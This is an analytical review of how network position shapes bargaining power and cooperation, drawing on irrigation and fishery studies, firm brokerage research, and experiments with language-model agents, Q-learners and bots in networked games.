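| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.38 | 1.54 | 0.77 |

At 0.4, the formula ranks C, the middle position, highest. At −0.4, it ranks B and D first, then C, then the ends, which matches the order of points per deal. Cook and colleagues had expected C to be as weak against B and D as the ends were, so the formula predicts C's rank better than they did.

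Bonacich's formula does worse when the person in the middle is a hub. Adding a third branch to the line gives C three links, while its neighbours have two each and the people at the ends have one. In Cook and colleagues' simulations of this network, C's neighbours took 15.2 of the 24 points when they traded with C. But the formula's scores stay in the ratio 3:2:1 whatever β is, so C always scores highest. Bonacich got the right order only by letting the people at the ends count towards their neighbours' scores but not the reverse, and called this an ad hoc solution. The simulations are weaker evidence than the experiment on the line, because the researchers decided how the simulated traders would bargain.

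In a star, the hub's partners have nobody else to trade with, so the hub has the same advantage that B and D have on the line. Having many links therefore helps a bargainer most when their partners lack alternatives. *Network Brokerage* (Kwon et al., 2020) traces the idea of brokerage partly to betweenness and partly to the benefits of having exclusive exchange partners. On the line, C has the highest betweenness, but B has an exclusive partner, because A can make a large deal only with B.

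The way people trade may also affect how much they use their power. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* predicted that people would use their power less in reciprocal exchange, where they give without an agreed return, than in negotiated exchange, where they make binding agreements. A laboratory experiment partly supported the predictions.

The experiments measure who can get better terms, and they don't show that B and D are less cooperative than C. Every deal leaves both sides better off, two large deals produce 48 points however people divide them, and there is no common stock to run down, so we can't infer from the results who would overfish a lake.

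### Taking water first

Suppose the same five people farm along a canal and the water reaches A first. A now has the best position and E the worst, although the two farmers have the same degree and betweenness.

Janssen, Anderies and Cardenas (2011), in *Head-enders as stationary bandits in asymmetric commons*, compared laboratory and field experiments on irrigation, which combines two dilemmas. Farmers may free-ride on a canal that others pay for, and upstream farmers, or head-enders, may take too much of the water. In both kinds of experiment, head-enders took unequal shares, and downstream players revolted when those shares were very large compared with their own. Janssen and colleagues conclude that a group can succeed only if its head-enders restrain themselves.

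A stationary bandit stays in the same place and so has a reason to leave its victims enough to keep producing. An invented example shows when taking less leaves the head-ender better off. Five farmers hold 10 coins each, and every coin they spend on the canal brings in water worth 2 coins. If they all spend everything, the water is worth 100. The head-ender could take 60 and leave 10 for each of the others, who would get their money back. If the head-ender took all 100, the others would stop paying, and from the next round on the head-ender would pay alone and get water worth 20.

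| Rounds played | Head-ender's total, taking 60 each time | Head-ender's total, taking everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 180 | 140 |
| 5 | 300 | 180 |

Restraint leaves the head-ender better off from the third round. If the downstream farmers insisted on 15 each, the head-ender could take only 40 a round, and restraint would leave the head-ender better off only from the fifth. So the more the downstream farmers demand, the longer the head-ender must expect the arrangement to last for restraint to be worthwhile.

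A group can suffer even when its members only reduce their contributions. *Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas* (2012) describes a downward spiral among villagers in Colombia and Thailand. When the benefits in one round were unequal, the group contributed less in the next, which reduced efficiency and made both contributions and water shares still more unequal. In the example, suppose the head-ender takes 80 and the other four respond by halving their contributions, so that the water is worth only 60. If the head-ender takes four-fifths again, he gets 48 instead of 80, and each of the others gets 3 instead of 5. The upstream villagers in the experiments generally took more than an equal share, but they left enough for those downstream to keep contributing.

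These experiments record what each player pays in and takes out, so researchers can measure cooperation and earnings separately, and the two can differ widely. In the example, the restrained head-ender pays the same 10 coins as everyone else but gets six times as much water. Anyone who counted only contributions would mistake tail-enders who cut their payments for free-riders, although they are responding to how little water reached them. Takács, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, similarly suggest that people of lower rank in stable hierarchies may have little motivation to invest in cooperation.

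Leaving water for others isn't necessarily generous either, since the bandit in the example does it purely for profit. Announcing the last round in advance could help distinguish generosity from self-interest. A purely selfish head-ender would take everything in that round, because there would be no later contributions to lose.

The downstream players have influence only because the canal's upkeep depends on their money, much as the agent at the source in Bakker and colleagues' Supply Chain game needed others to help with repairs. If the canal needed no upkeep, they would have nothing to withhold, and the head-ender in the example would have no selfish reason to leave them any water.

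### Well-connected fishers and brokers in Hawaii

Fishers also compete for a common resource, but they can help each other by sharing information. In *When is brokerage negatively associated with economic benefits?*, Barnes, Kalberg and colleagues (2016) found that well-connected fishers in Hawaii's tuna fishery did better economically, while those who bridged groups did worse. In *When does it pay to cooperate?*, Barnes, Arita and colleagues (2016) then looked separately at two kinds of information.

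Hawaii's longline fleet had 129 active vessels in 2012 and earned about $94 million. Its fishers are Vietnamese-American, Euro-American or Korean-American. A survey of 143 vessel owners and captains, over 90% of the total, asked each to name up to ten people with whom they exchanged useful information. Short-term information included where the fish were and what they were doing. Long-term information included vessel technology, gear maintenance and hiring. By the researchers' measure of how closely links followed ethnicity, only about 6% or 7% of links connected fishers from different ethnic groups.

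The study used three measures of position:

- Prominence is the number of people who named a fisher. Captains averaged about four in the short-term network, but one had 23.
- Efficiency is the share of a fisher's contacts that are non-redundant. It is high when the contacts have few links to each other.
- Inter-ethnic ties are a fisher's links to people in another ethnic group.

Barnes and colleagues related these measures to revenue in 2012, after adjusting for trip length, crew size, costs, education, experience, ethnicity, and the age and size of the vessel. For captains, they used revenue from 853 tuna trips by 84 people. For owners, they used the annual revenue of 91 vessels. Converted to percentages, the results are:

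| Difference in position | Captains: revenue per trip | Owners: revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many people name the fisher | 3.5% higher | 6% higher |
| Efficiency is 10% higher | 2.5% lower | 4% lower |

The gain from being named twice as often is about $2,400 for an average trip, which brought in about $67,700, and about $46,000 a year for an average vessel. Captains with more inter-ethnic ties had significantly lower revenue. The researchers left this measure out of the owners' analysis because it overlapped too much with the other two.

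Higher efficiency was associated with lower revenue in both the short-term and long-term information networks. The result for owners is uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from a large loss to a very small gain. Barnes and colleagues had expected brokers to lose from exchanging short-term information and gain from exchanging long-term information, because fishers guard the location of a shoal closely but talk more openly about equipment.

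#### How strong is the evidence about brokers?

The captains' results are less certain than the 853 trips suggest, because each captain made about ten trips but had only one position in the network. The evidence about position therefore comes from 84 people. Barnes and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from their data, but they don't say whether they drew individual trips or captains. If they drew trips, they will have underestimated the uncertainty.

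Efficiency is also a doubtful measure of brokerage. A fisher with a single contact has no redundant contacts and so scores 1, the maximum, as does a fisher who connects several separate groups. Some of the low-earning "brokers" may therefore be peripheral fishers with few contacts. Adjusting for prominence only partly corrects for this, because prominence counts the people who named the fisher, not those the fisher named.

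Inter-ethnic ties don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that bridging groups goes with lower revenue. The size of the difference is harder to determine because the analysis uses the logarithm of the number of ties, which is undefined for the many captains who had none. Barnes and colleagues don't explain how they handled these zeros. If they added one to each count, a captain's first inter-ethnic tie would go with about 13% less revenue per trip.

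#### Does brokerage cause the loss?

Barnes and colleagues suspect that fishers withhold valuable information from anyone who also talks to "the competition", so a fisher with contacts in two groups may hear less from both. Their suspicion is plausible because field researchers have repeatedly observed mistrust between the ethnic groups.

But the causation could also run the other way. Successful fishers may attract contacts because others want their advice, and fishers who are doing badly may look for help outside their own group. The survey recorded the network only once, so it can't show whether the links or the earnings came first. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their estimates as upper bounds. They also suggest that brokers may get something other than money, such as prestige, which might explain why people keep these links if they are costly.

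The pattern may not hold in other fisheries. Barnes and colleagues cite a study of charter fishing on the Great Lakes by Mueller and colleagues (2008), in which highly successful fishers exchanged information with more people both inside and outside their groups. Information from outside the group tended to be more reliable there.

### Why brokers do better in firms

Brokers in firms usually seem to do well. Burt studied 673 managers in one firm's supply chain and found that pay, good evaluations and promotions went disproportionately to people whose contacts spanned structural holes. Their ideas were also more likely to impress others. In *The Network Structure of Social Capital*, Burt reviewed a wider range of evidence and concluded that, with some exceptions, people's advantages come more from brokerage than from belonging to a close-knit group.

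These advantages seem to depend on direct contacts. In *Secondhand brokerage*, Burt (2007) found that among managers, bankers and analysts, moving information between people one knows only indirectly often had little or no value. A local measure such as Burt's constraint may therefore be enough for studying people's earnings in firms, without calculating betweenness.

Even inside organisations, brokers don't always get the most new information. Aral and Van Alstyne (2011), in *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off*, tested this using the content of workplace emails. A contact in another group is more likely to say something new, but people usually talk more with close colleagues. For example, if a distant contact sends two messages a week and 80% of the content is new, while a close colleague sends twenty and 20% is new, the close colleague provides 4 messages' worth of new information and the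 distant contact only 1.6. Aral and Van Alstyne conclude that the information benefits of brokerage depend on the environment. Tuna move around, so a fisher probably needs frequent reports more than rare ones from an unusual source.

Incentives also differ, because a firm benefits when one department learns from another and can reward the manager who made the connection, while a fisher who passes on the location of a shoal helps a rival catch the same fish. Mistrust between ethnic groups could also explain why brokers do worse in Hawaii. Since the fishery differs from Burt's firms in all these ways, comparing them can't show which difference matters most. Brokers don't gain in every firm either. Barnes and colleagues cite Xiao and Tsui (2007), who found in Chinese high-tech companies that the usual benefits can reverse where people value working collectively.

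Burt's findings, like the fishery data, leave the cause uncertain. A promotion can bring a manager into contact with more departments, and a talented manager may attract both varied contacts and higher pay.

### High earnings and care for the stock

Barnes and colleagues treat the exchange of information as cooperation. It helps the fisher who receives the information, but it may not help the fish stock, and may even harm it if better-informed crews deplete it faster. Hawaii's fleet has a total catch limit for bigeye tuna, its main target. Barnes and colleagues point out that the benefit of being well connected could not last if everyone sought more contacts, because the fleet's total catch is limited. A hub's higher revenue could therefore come partly at other fishers' expense, and we cannot tell from it whether the hub limits its own catch.

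The best evidence on harvesting behaviour comes from sharks that longline fishers catch by accident. *Social Networks Matter*, a doctoral thesis on the same fishery, combined the network with five years of catch data. The fishers formed three information-sharing groups that largely matched ethnicity, and shark catches differed significantly between these groups even after adjusting for where and when they fished and for differences between vessels and captains. Fishers whose links were mostly outside their own ethnic group had shark catches closer to those of their contacts than to those of their ethnic group.

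This suggests that fishers' contacts affect how they fish, perhaps because news about avoiding sharks spreads within groups and seldom between them. Fishers might also choose contacts who already fish as they do. Because the comparison is between groups, it doesn't show whether hubs or brokers catch fewer sharks than other members of their group.

The thesis also found that ethnicity mattered a good deal to how well connected fishers were, but formal leadership did not. Its author doubts that fishery representatives and industry leaders are effective channels for information. A campaign to reduce shark catches might therefore do better to start with the fishers whom many others name, although nobody has tested whether the others would follow.

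## Language-model agents that see only some of the others

Hawaii's longline fishers all compete for the same fish, whoever they talk to. Ilami and Heydari (2026) set up a similar arrangement with language models in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*. Ten agents play every game together, and the links determine only whose past actions each agent can see. The Llama 4 agents of Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues saw exactly the neighbours they played with, so that experiment couldn't separate the effect of seeing a neighbour from the effect of playing with it.

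All ten agents run the same model with the same prompt. They play 20 rounds, can't send messages and never see each other's payoffs. Each agent remembers its own actions and gets an anonymous summary of the last round, such as the total in the common pool. The researchers add the links after round 1 and keep them fixed. They run 1,080 episodes across six games.

### Seeing more of the others

In the public-goods game, each agent gets 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put in a pool. The pool grows fivefold and all ten agents split it equally, so each token contributed returns half a token to the giver and 5 tokens to the group as a whole. Ilami and Heydari measure welfare as the group's total payoff, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. Welfare was 9,299 with no links, when agents saw only the total, and 5,514 when everyone also saw what everyone else gave. These figures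 correspond to average contributions of about 13.1 and 5.7 tokens per agent per round.

The researchers tried seven amounts of information, from no links to all 90 possible links, and placed the links at random. The two extremes were:

| Game | What the group needs | Welfare, no links | Welfare, 90 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Agents to try an unknown option | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Number guessing | Guesses that add up to a hidden number | −8,640 | −5,665 |
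| Stag hunt | All ten to choose the risky option | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Public goods | High contributions | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Threshold public goods | 800 tokens in total, after which everyone earns more | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Crowded bar | No more than six agents at the bar | 192 | 125 |

More observation generally went with higher welfare in the first two games and lower welfare in the last three. The stag hunt showed no clear trend. Ilami and Heydari argue that observation spreads whatever agents are already inclined to do, which helps when the group needs agreement or a discovery that everyone can use, but hurts when agents are inclined to free-ride or crowd into the same place.

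In the bar game, each of ten agents earns 10 for going to the bar if at most six go, −2 for going if seven or more go, and 1 for staying home. Welfare would have been about 821 if six agents had gone every round, and 128 if all ten had stayed home every round. When every agent could see all the others, the group earned slightly less than if everyone had stayed home.

In the threshold game, welfare fell to 3,057 at 40 links, recovered to 3,572 at 70 and then dropped to its lowest point at 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that seeing other agents spreads free-riding but also helps agents reach the threshold together. They don't present the overall pattern as a general law, and only one of their games involves crowding.

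### Who sees whom

The researchers then fixed the number of links at 40, so that each agent saw four others on average, and compared four structures in which all links ran both ways. The hub network had a few hubs, while each agent in the regular network had four links. The expander was well mixed, with no separate groups. The barbell had two tight groups joined by a bridge, and its reported measurements match two groups of five with a single link between them.

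The structure made a statistically significant difference in all three games with free-riding or crowding. In the other three, it either made no significant difference or changed welfare by less than 2%.

| Structure | Public goods: tokens per agent per round | Threshold game: welfare | Bar game: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 12.3 | 3,567 | 163 |
| Expander | 10.7 | 3,425 | 151 |
| Regular | 12.1 | 3,135 | 124 |
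| Barbell | 7.1 | 3,110 | 110 |

The barbell network had the lowest welfare in all three games, 13% to 33% below the hub network, which had the highest. But it was clearly worse than every other structure only in the public-goods game. In the other two games, its difference from the regular network could easily be due to chance. In the threshold game, 40 randomly placed links also did no better than the barbell. The hub network's lead is uncertain too, because it practically tied with the regular network in the public-goods game.

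### Copying and the bridge

Ilami and Heydari describe the agents' behaviour with a simple model of imitation. For agent i, it amounts to

next actionᵢ = (1 − η − κ) × own last action + κ × average last action of the agents it sees + η × target

Here κ is the strength of copying, and η is the strength of the pull towards a target that depends on the game.

An example shows why little influence crosses the bridge. Suppose each agent in one group of the barbell gives 5 tokens and each agent in the other gives 15. Most agents in the first group see only others who give 5. The bridge agent sees four who give 5 and one who gives 15, an average of 7. Even if it gave 7 itself, each of its group mates would see one agent giving 7 and three giving 5, an average of only 5.5.

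In Ilami and Heydari's account, low contributions therefore become stable inside each group, and too little information arrives from outside to correct them. In many imitation models, tight groups protect cooperation because cooperators in them earn more and other agents copy them. The language-model agents can't see payoffs, so they can't copy whoever earned most.

The agents did copy what they saw. In the public-goods game, an agent raised its contribution by about 0.38 tokens more than it otherwise would have if the agents it could see had given one token more in the last round. It hardly responded to individual agents it couldn't see.

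But copying alone can't explain the low contributions. Suppose two agents give 16 and 4 tokens, and each moves a quarter of the way towards the other. They now give 13 and 7, so the total is still 20. In the equation, copying also leaves the whole group's total unchanged if all agents have the same number of two-way links, as they do in the regular network and very nearly do in the barbell. The equation therefore predicts almost the same total contribution in both networks, yet agents gave 12.1 tokens in one and 7.1 in the other.

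Something must push contributions down as they spread. Perhaps agents follow low contributors more readily than high ones. If the agent giving 16 drops to 13 but the agent giving 4 still gives 4, the total falls from 20 to 17. The researchers could check this by measuring upward and downward copying separately in their records.

The idea that groups lack outside news has another weakness. Every agent learns the pool's total after each round, whatever its links, so an agent in a low-giving group could work out that the other group gives more. The regular network also counts against this idea, because behaviour should spread fastest through it, yet it did about as badly as the barbell in two of the three games. In those two games, structures whose agents had unequal numbers of links did better than those whose agents had equal numbers. The hubs may therefore have mattered more than the absence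 of separate groups, though four structures are too few to tell.

### What the hubs and bridge agents did

Ilami and Heydari don't report, in the paper or its supplement, how much the hubs or the bridge agents contributed. The hub network's good results could come from generous hubs, from outer agents that respond well to hubs, or from outer agents that see fewer others. The researchers logged every action, so they could calculate contributions by position.

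Even then, an experiment with two-way links couldn't separate the effect of seeing many agents from the effect of being seen by many, because a hub would do both. Separating them would require one network where the hub sees every other agent but none of them see it, and another where they all see the hub but it sees none of them.

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the first arrangement in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*. In their public-goods game, five agents contributed to a pool, and only a manager saw what each one gave. Agents running Grok 3 contributed something 16% of the time without a manager and 100% of the time with one. But the manager could also punish and reward, and the managed groups could exchange messages. Messages alone raised Grok 3's rate to about 95%, so the manager's ability to see everyone's contributions may have added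 very little.

All of Ilami and Heydari's agents ran qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model far behind today's best. Other models may respond differently to the same information. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested a task in which agents could help each other without losing anything themselves. Hiding the other agents' earnings and public messages, along with each agent's own private notes, had effects that varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, did 15% worse.

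### Cooperative and selfish personalities at the hubs

Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, gave language-model agents different personalities and tested what happens when certain personalities occupy the hubs. Fifty agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of their neighbours and can treat each neighbour differently. The links also determine what an agent sees when it plays a neighbour: their past games together, the neighbour's personality type, and the share of all the agent's neighbours that cooperated in the last round.

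The personalities come from the 16 types of the Myers-Briggs questionnaire. In games between two agents running LLaMA-3.2-3B, the "feeling" types cooperated 76% of the time and the "thinking" types 22%.

Qiu compared regular networks, small-world networks and scale-free networks, which have hubs. In all three sets of runs, agents cooperated most in the regular network, and less in the small-world networks as more links were rewired. The scale-free network came third once and last twice. Qiu attributes the regular network's lead to its tightly connected neighbourhoods, but it had the fewest triangles of linked agents in Qiu's measurements. It was also the only network in which every agent had the same number of links, which might matter more. With Gemma 3 in place of LLaMA, the scale-free network came first, so the ranking depends on the model.

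For the hub test, Qiu took the best-connected 10% of agents in a scale-free network and gave them all either a warm, sociable personality or a commanding, goal-driven one. The other agents had random personalities. A link counts as cooperative only if both agents cooperate:

| Network | Sociable hubs | Random personalities | Commanding hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 agents, first run | 67.5% | 43.8% | 28.0% |
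| 50 agents, second run | 70.4% | 56.5% | 36.8% |
| 50 agents, third run | 54.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% |
| 100 agents | 66.9% | 46.0% | 31.0% |
| 300 agents | 61.5% | 46.2% | 38.8% |

The order was the same every time, so the hubs' personalities clearly affected the result. Qiu concludes that they strictly dictate the outcome, and points out that cooperation can rise from 28% with commanding hubs to 67% with sociable ones. Compared with random personalities, sociable hubs added between 6 and 24 percentage points in the networks of 50.

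#### How much did the other agents change?

Much of the difference could come from the hubs' own choices. In a 50-agent network of this kind, roughly half the links involve one of the five hubs. Suppose every other agent cooperates 60% of the time, whatever the hubs do. Both agents then cooperate on 36% of the links between non-hubs. On a hub's links, both cooperate 60% of the time if the hub always cooperates, and never if it always defects. Overall, about 48% of links are cooperative in the first case and 18% in the second, a gap of 30 points with no change in the other agents' behaviour. The gap in Qiu's first run was 39.5 points.

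Qiu doesn't report results for only the links that don't involve a hub, which would show how much the hubs influenced everyone else. Qiu also doesn't report a comparison in which five agents at the edge of the network get the same personalities as the hubs. Replacing five random agents with five cooperative ones should raise cooperation wherever they are, so this comparison would show how much depends on being a hub.

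The neighbours may also have responded to the hub's label instead of its actions. Qiu found that, in two-player games, agents without a personality of their own cooperated more with partners labelled as feeling types. Hiding the hubs' labels would test whether the hubs' behaviour alone has the same effect.

#### When seeing neighbours helps

When Qiu removed the information about what neighbours had done in the last round, cooperation fell to about 24% in every network, including the regular network, where it had been 48%. Seeing others was therefore associated with more cooperation in Qiu's study but less in Ilami and Heydari's public-goods game.

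Ilami and Heydari listed individual agents' actions, while Qiu's prompt gave a percentage followed by what most neighbours had chosen. *Integrated Design and Governance of Agentic AI Systems through Adaptive Information Modulation* (2024) reports that such percentages made language-model agents unreliable, because a figure like 70% could completely determine whether they cooperated. The games, models and personalities also differed between Qiu's study and Ilami and Heydari's, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

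### The same agent at the hub or at the edge

Two other studies made the comparison missing from Qiu's experiment, though neither used a shared resource. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), agents settle on a common name for something while a few stubborn agents insist on another. It never took more stubborn agents to overturn the established name when they were at hubs than when they were placed at random, and random placement never required more than placing them among agents with few links.

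*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) put one disruptive agent in a star network through which four agents exchanged messages. The others cooperated 13% of the time when it was the hub and about 28% when it was an outer agent. But even with no disruptive agent in the star, agents cooperated only 24% of the time. The wording of the prompt caused much of this low cooperation. When the prompt didn't mention that messages followed a star, cooperation was 88%, even though the links were the same.

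### Language models in a fishery

Common-pool experiments with language models usually give every agent the same position. For example, the common-pool game in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has up to 256 players, who see only how many others held back in the last round.

Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, came closest to varying network position. Five agents fish from a stock of up to 100 units for 12 months. Whatever they leave doubles each month, up to that limit, so the group can safely take half. The prompt describes how certain pairs of agents relate, for instance that they trust each other, and these pairs form a chain, a star or a tree. Everyone still sees every catch and joins the same discussion, so a link changes only how the prompt describes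 a relationship.

The arrangement mattered a lot for some models. When the prompt told linked agents running LLaMA-3.3-70B to follow each other's proposals, the group's sustainability score was 41 points higher in a chain, 27 in a star and 0.3 in a tree than with a prompt that mentioned no relationships. GPT-4.1's scores hardly changed in any arrangement. Each condition had only five runs, and Shen and colleagues report only group results. Their game records every agent's monthly catch, so they could check whether the agent at the centre of the star took more fish than the other four.

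## Tests of cause: placed agents and links that agents choose

If the best-connected person in a group also cooperates the most, having many links may have made that person cooperative, or others may have sought out someone who was already cooperative. A survey that records the network only once, like the one of Hawaii's fishers, would show the same pattern either way. Researchers can tell the two apart by letting people choose their links and recording whether links or cooperation changes first, or by putting agents in positions they did not choose.

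### Cooperative people gain links

Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017) showed in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* that behaviour can determine network position. A questionnaire classified 360 people as prosocial or egoistic, on average 26 days before they played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in networks of 12. Everyone started with three partners. After each round, players could drop a partner and get a random new one, but the dropped partner got no replacement.

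Players were far more likely to drop a partner who had defected (41%) than one who had cooperated (15%). In networks with equal numbers of prosocial people and egoists, prosocial people had gained an average of 0.48 links by the end and egoists had lost 0.36. Everyone began with the same number of links and answered the questionnaire beforehand, so their positions can't have caused their dispositions. The final gap was small, at about 3.5 links for prosocial people and 2.6 for egoists, but it would probably have been larger if new partners had known a player's record.

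Other people may also treat a central person better. In *Social Networks as Contract Enforcement*, Chandrasekhar, Kinnan and Larreguy randomly assigned partners for high-stakes games in 34 Indian villages, and people with more central partners cooperated more. A hub might therefore cooperate because its partners do, which would be an effect of position that works through other people's behaviour.

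### When links and strategies change together

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) gave an early model of this process in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*. A thousand agents start with the same number of links, 30 each in the main runs, and half start as cooperators. Each step updates either a strategy or a link. Strategies spread as agents imitate neighbours with higher total payoffs.

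The link rule reflects the fact that everyone, including a defector, earns more from a cooperating partner. An agent A therefore keeps its links to cooperators and tries to move a link away from a defector B. If B is content with the link, A succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (A's payoff − B's payoff)))

and the link goes to a random neighbour of B. If A and B both defect, both want to move the link, and the same formula decides which of them keeps its end. With β at 0.005, an agent that is 20 points ahead gets its way only about 52% of the time.

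In the hardest game tested, two cooperators got 1 point each and two defectors got 0. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. Cooperators died out if links changed slowly, but took over if link updates were more than about four times as frequent as strategy updates. This threshold was higher when agents had more links.

The largest hubs appeared near the threshold. Only a few cooperators survived there, and they became hubs because links kept moving to them. When links changed faster, more cooperators survived and competed for the same links, so links were spread more evenly across the network.

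These hubs got their positions by cooperating, but hubs also help cooperation spread when agents imitate each other. The final network can't show how much each process contributed. One way to find out would be to freeze the links once hubs have formed, give all the agents new strategies at random, and see how much cooperation returns.

### Learners that choose their partners

The Q-learners in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* played random neighbours in the experiments described earlier. In the other half of the study, Son and colleagues let each of 32 agents choose a partner from all the others in every round. A second neural network made this choice, taking the other agents' recent actions as input and learning from the payoffs of games with the partners it selected. They ran each setting for 200,000 rounds with 20 seeds.

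In the single runs shown in detail, agents often chose partners that mostly cooperated and seldom chose those that exploited others. A popular cooperator therefore played several games per round, like a hub, while a defector usually played only the game it had chosen. Popularity could also hurt a cooperator, because defectors prefer cooperative partners too. A cooperator gains 0.2 from a game with another cooperator and loses 0.3 in a game with a defector, so if two of each choose it, it loses 0.2 overall.

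Son and colleagues also varied what agents knew about each other. When agents saw only a partner's last action and ID number, less than 30% of games ended in mutual cooperation, significantly lower than without the ID number. When they saw the ID number and the last five or ten actions, mutual cooperation rose above 50%, and the difference from agents without the ID number was no longer clear.

Their explanation is that agents who recognise each other can learn a separate response to each partner. A defector only needs to learn how to treat the partner it picks, but a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against every defector that picks it. On this account, cooperating makes an agent a hub, and being a hub makes it harder for the agent to learn to defend itself.

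The experiment doesn't test this directly, because both neural networks received the identifying number. In an earlier study that Son and colleagues build on, only the network that chose partners could in effect tell agents apart, and cooperation emerged even with one-step histories. Recognition may therefore harm cooperation when agents use it to decide how to play, rather than to choose partners.

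### A planner that recommends links

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a program to recommend changes to the links in groups of 16 people. Cooperating cost a player 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. After every round, the program used information about who had cooperated to suggest links to make or break, which the players could accept or reject. It had learned by trial and error with simulated players, whose behaviour the researchers had fitted to data from human groups.

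About 70% of people cooperated in the first round. By round 15, cooperation depended strongly on how the links had changed:

| Recommendations | Groups | Cooperation in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed links) | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random | 13 | 57.0% |
| Separate defectors from cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 13 | 77.7% |

The trained planner almost always recommended new links between cooperators, and it broke up links between defectors. It often connected defectors to cooperators early in the game but recommended cutting more of those links later. This produced a dense core and a sparser periphery. Cooperators made up 96.7% of the core and defectors 61.2% of the periphery. In the last round, cooperators had about six more links than defectors.

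The planner recommended links based on what people had just done, so their behaviour largely determined their position. These final networks alone therefore don't show that a place in the core makes people cooperate. Defectors always earned at least as much on average as cooperators, so higher earnings don't explain why cooperators kept cooperating.

McKee and colleagues argue that position also affected behaviour, because defectors in small, cooperative neighbourhoods had a reason to start cooperating. A simple rule that copied the planner's pattern of recommendations worked about as well in 14 new groups. The number of links can't explain the planner's success, because cooperation fell when another planner produced a similar number but ignored people's choices. It fell even faster when a planner added as many links as possible.

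These experiments randomly assigned groups to planners, but not people to the core or the periphery. The condition with random recommendations comes closer, because luck partly determined who got offers of new links. The data are public, so researchers could check whether people who happened to get more of these offers later cooperated more or less.

#### Bots that help people cut links

*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) used the same costs and benefits, but simple bots inside the network offered people chances to change links. When the bots offered chances to cut links to defectors, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. When they offered only new links to cooperators, cooperation fell from 69.9% to 31.7%. The two studies don't contradict each other, because McKee's planner made both kinds of suggestion and changed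 the mix over time.

In this experiment, people with more neighbours were less likely to cooperate, after adjusting for how many of their neighbours cooperated. If two people each have three cooperating neighbours, the one with more neighbours also has more defecting neighbours and pays more to cooperate, so the result doesn't show that hubs are more selfish.

In a second experiment, a single bot started with five links in each group of 16 people. It dropped neighbours who defected and helped the others find cooperative partners. Cooperation rose, and the bot moved to the edge of the network, so measuring its position only at the end of the game would have made it look unimportant.

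### Eight language models that rewire their links

Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, let language-model agents change their own links. Eight agents started with $1 each and played 16 rounds with the same costs and benefits as McKee's groups. After each round, agents could keep or drop a randomly selected neighbour, or add or skip a randomly selected stranger, based on the other agent's last action. The agents ran on Mistral, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Phi-3, small open-weight models far less capable than today's best.

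Groups of cooperative models tended to gain links, while groups running Gemma 3, which cooperated less, lost them. This fits the idea that cooperation attracts links, but it only compares groups. Fardnia and colleagues don't report which agents in a group ended up with the most links, so we don't know whether cooperators became hubs. In a group of eight, no agent can have more than seven links. The researchers also don't say how many runs they averaged.

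They conclude that a random starting network greatly improves cooperation. However, the starting networks also differed in their number of links:

| Starting network | Average links at the start, mixed groups | Cooperation, mixed groups | Cooperation, Gemma 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | 6.25 | 66% | 19% |
| Barabási–Albert | 3.5 | 70% | 47% |
| Erdős–Rényi (random) | 2.5 | 76% | 76% |

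Cooperating in the first round cost an average of 31 cents in the small-world network and 12.5 cents in the random one. Agents also had to defect when they couldn't afford to cooperate. An agent linked only to defectors would run short of money after three rounds of cooperating if it had six links, and after ten if it had two. Some of the difference may therefore come from the cost of cooperating rather than the shape of the network. Starting all three networks with the same number of links would test this.

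Agents also cooperated more often with a prompt to maximise their own wealth (89% of the time) than with a neutral prompt (65%).

### Bots in central and peripheral places

When researchers decide where an agent goes, its behaviour can't be the reason for its position. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) chose the positions of bots in networks with 4,000 people across 230 sessions. Each network had 20 positions, including a few hubs, and people got theirs at random.

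In the colour coordination game, everyone chose one of three colours and could see only their neighbours' colours. The group had five minutes to reach a state where no two neighbours had the same colour, and everyone earned more if the group finished sooner. Shirado and Christakis distinguish this from a social dilemma, since nobody gains by letting the group down. The game is hard because each person may have made the best choice for their own neighbourhood while a conflict remains that no single change can fix.

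In most sessions, three bots replaced three of the people. They took the three places with the most links, the three with the fewest, or three random ones. Normally a bot picked the colour that was least common among its neighbours, but in some sessions it chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. Groups without bots solved the game in 20 of 30 sessions, with a median time of 232 seconds. *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*, the study's supplement, gives the results for the sessions with bots:

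| Place of the bots | No random choices | 10% random | 30% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most links | 12 of 20 solved, 171 s | 17 of 20, 103 s | 10 of 20, 298 s |
| Random | 9 of 20, 300 s | 11 of 20, 269 s | 10 of 20, 297 s |
| Fewest links | 10 of 20, 267 s | 13 of 20, 159 s | 14 of 20, 71 s |

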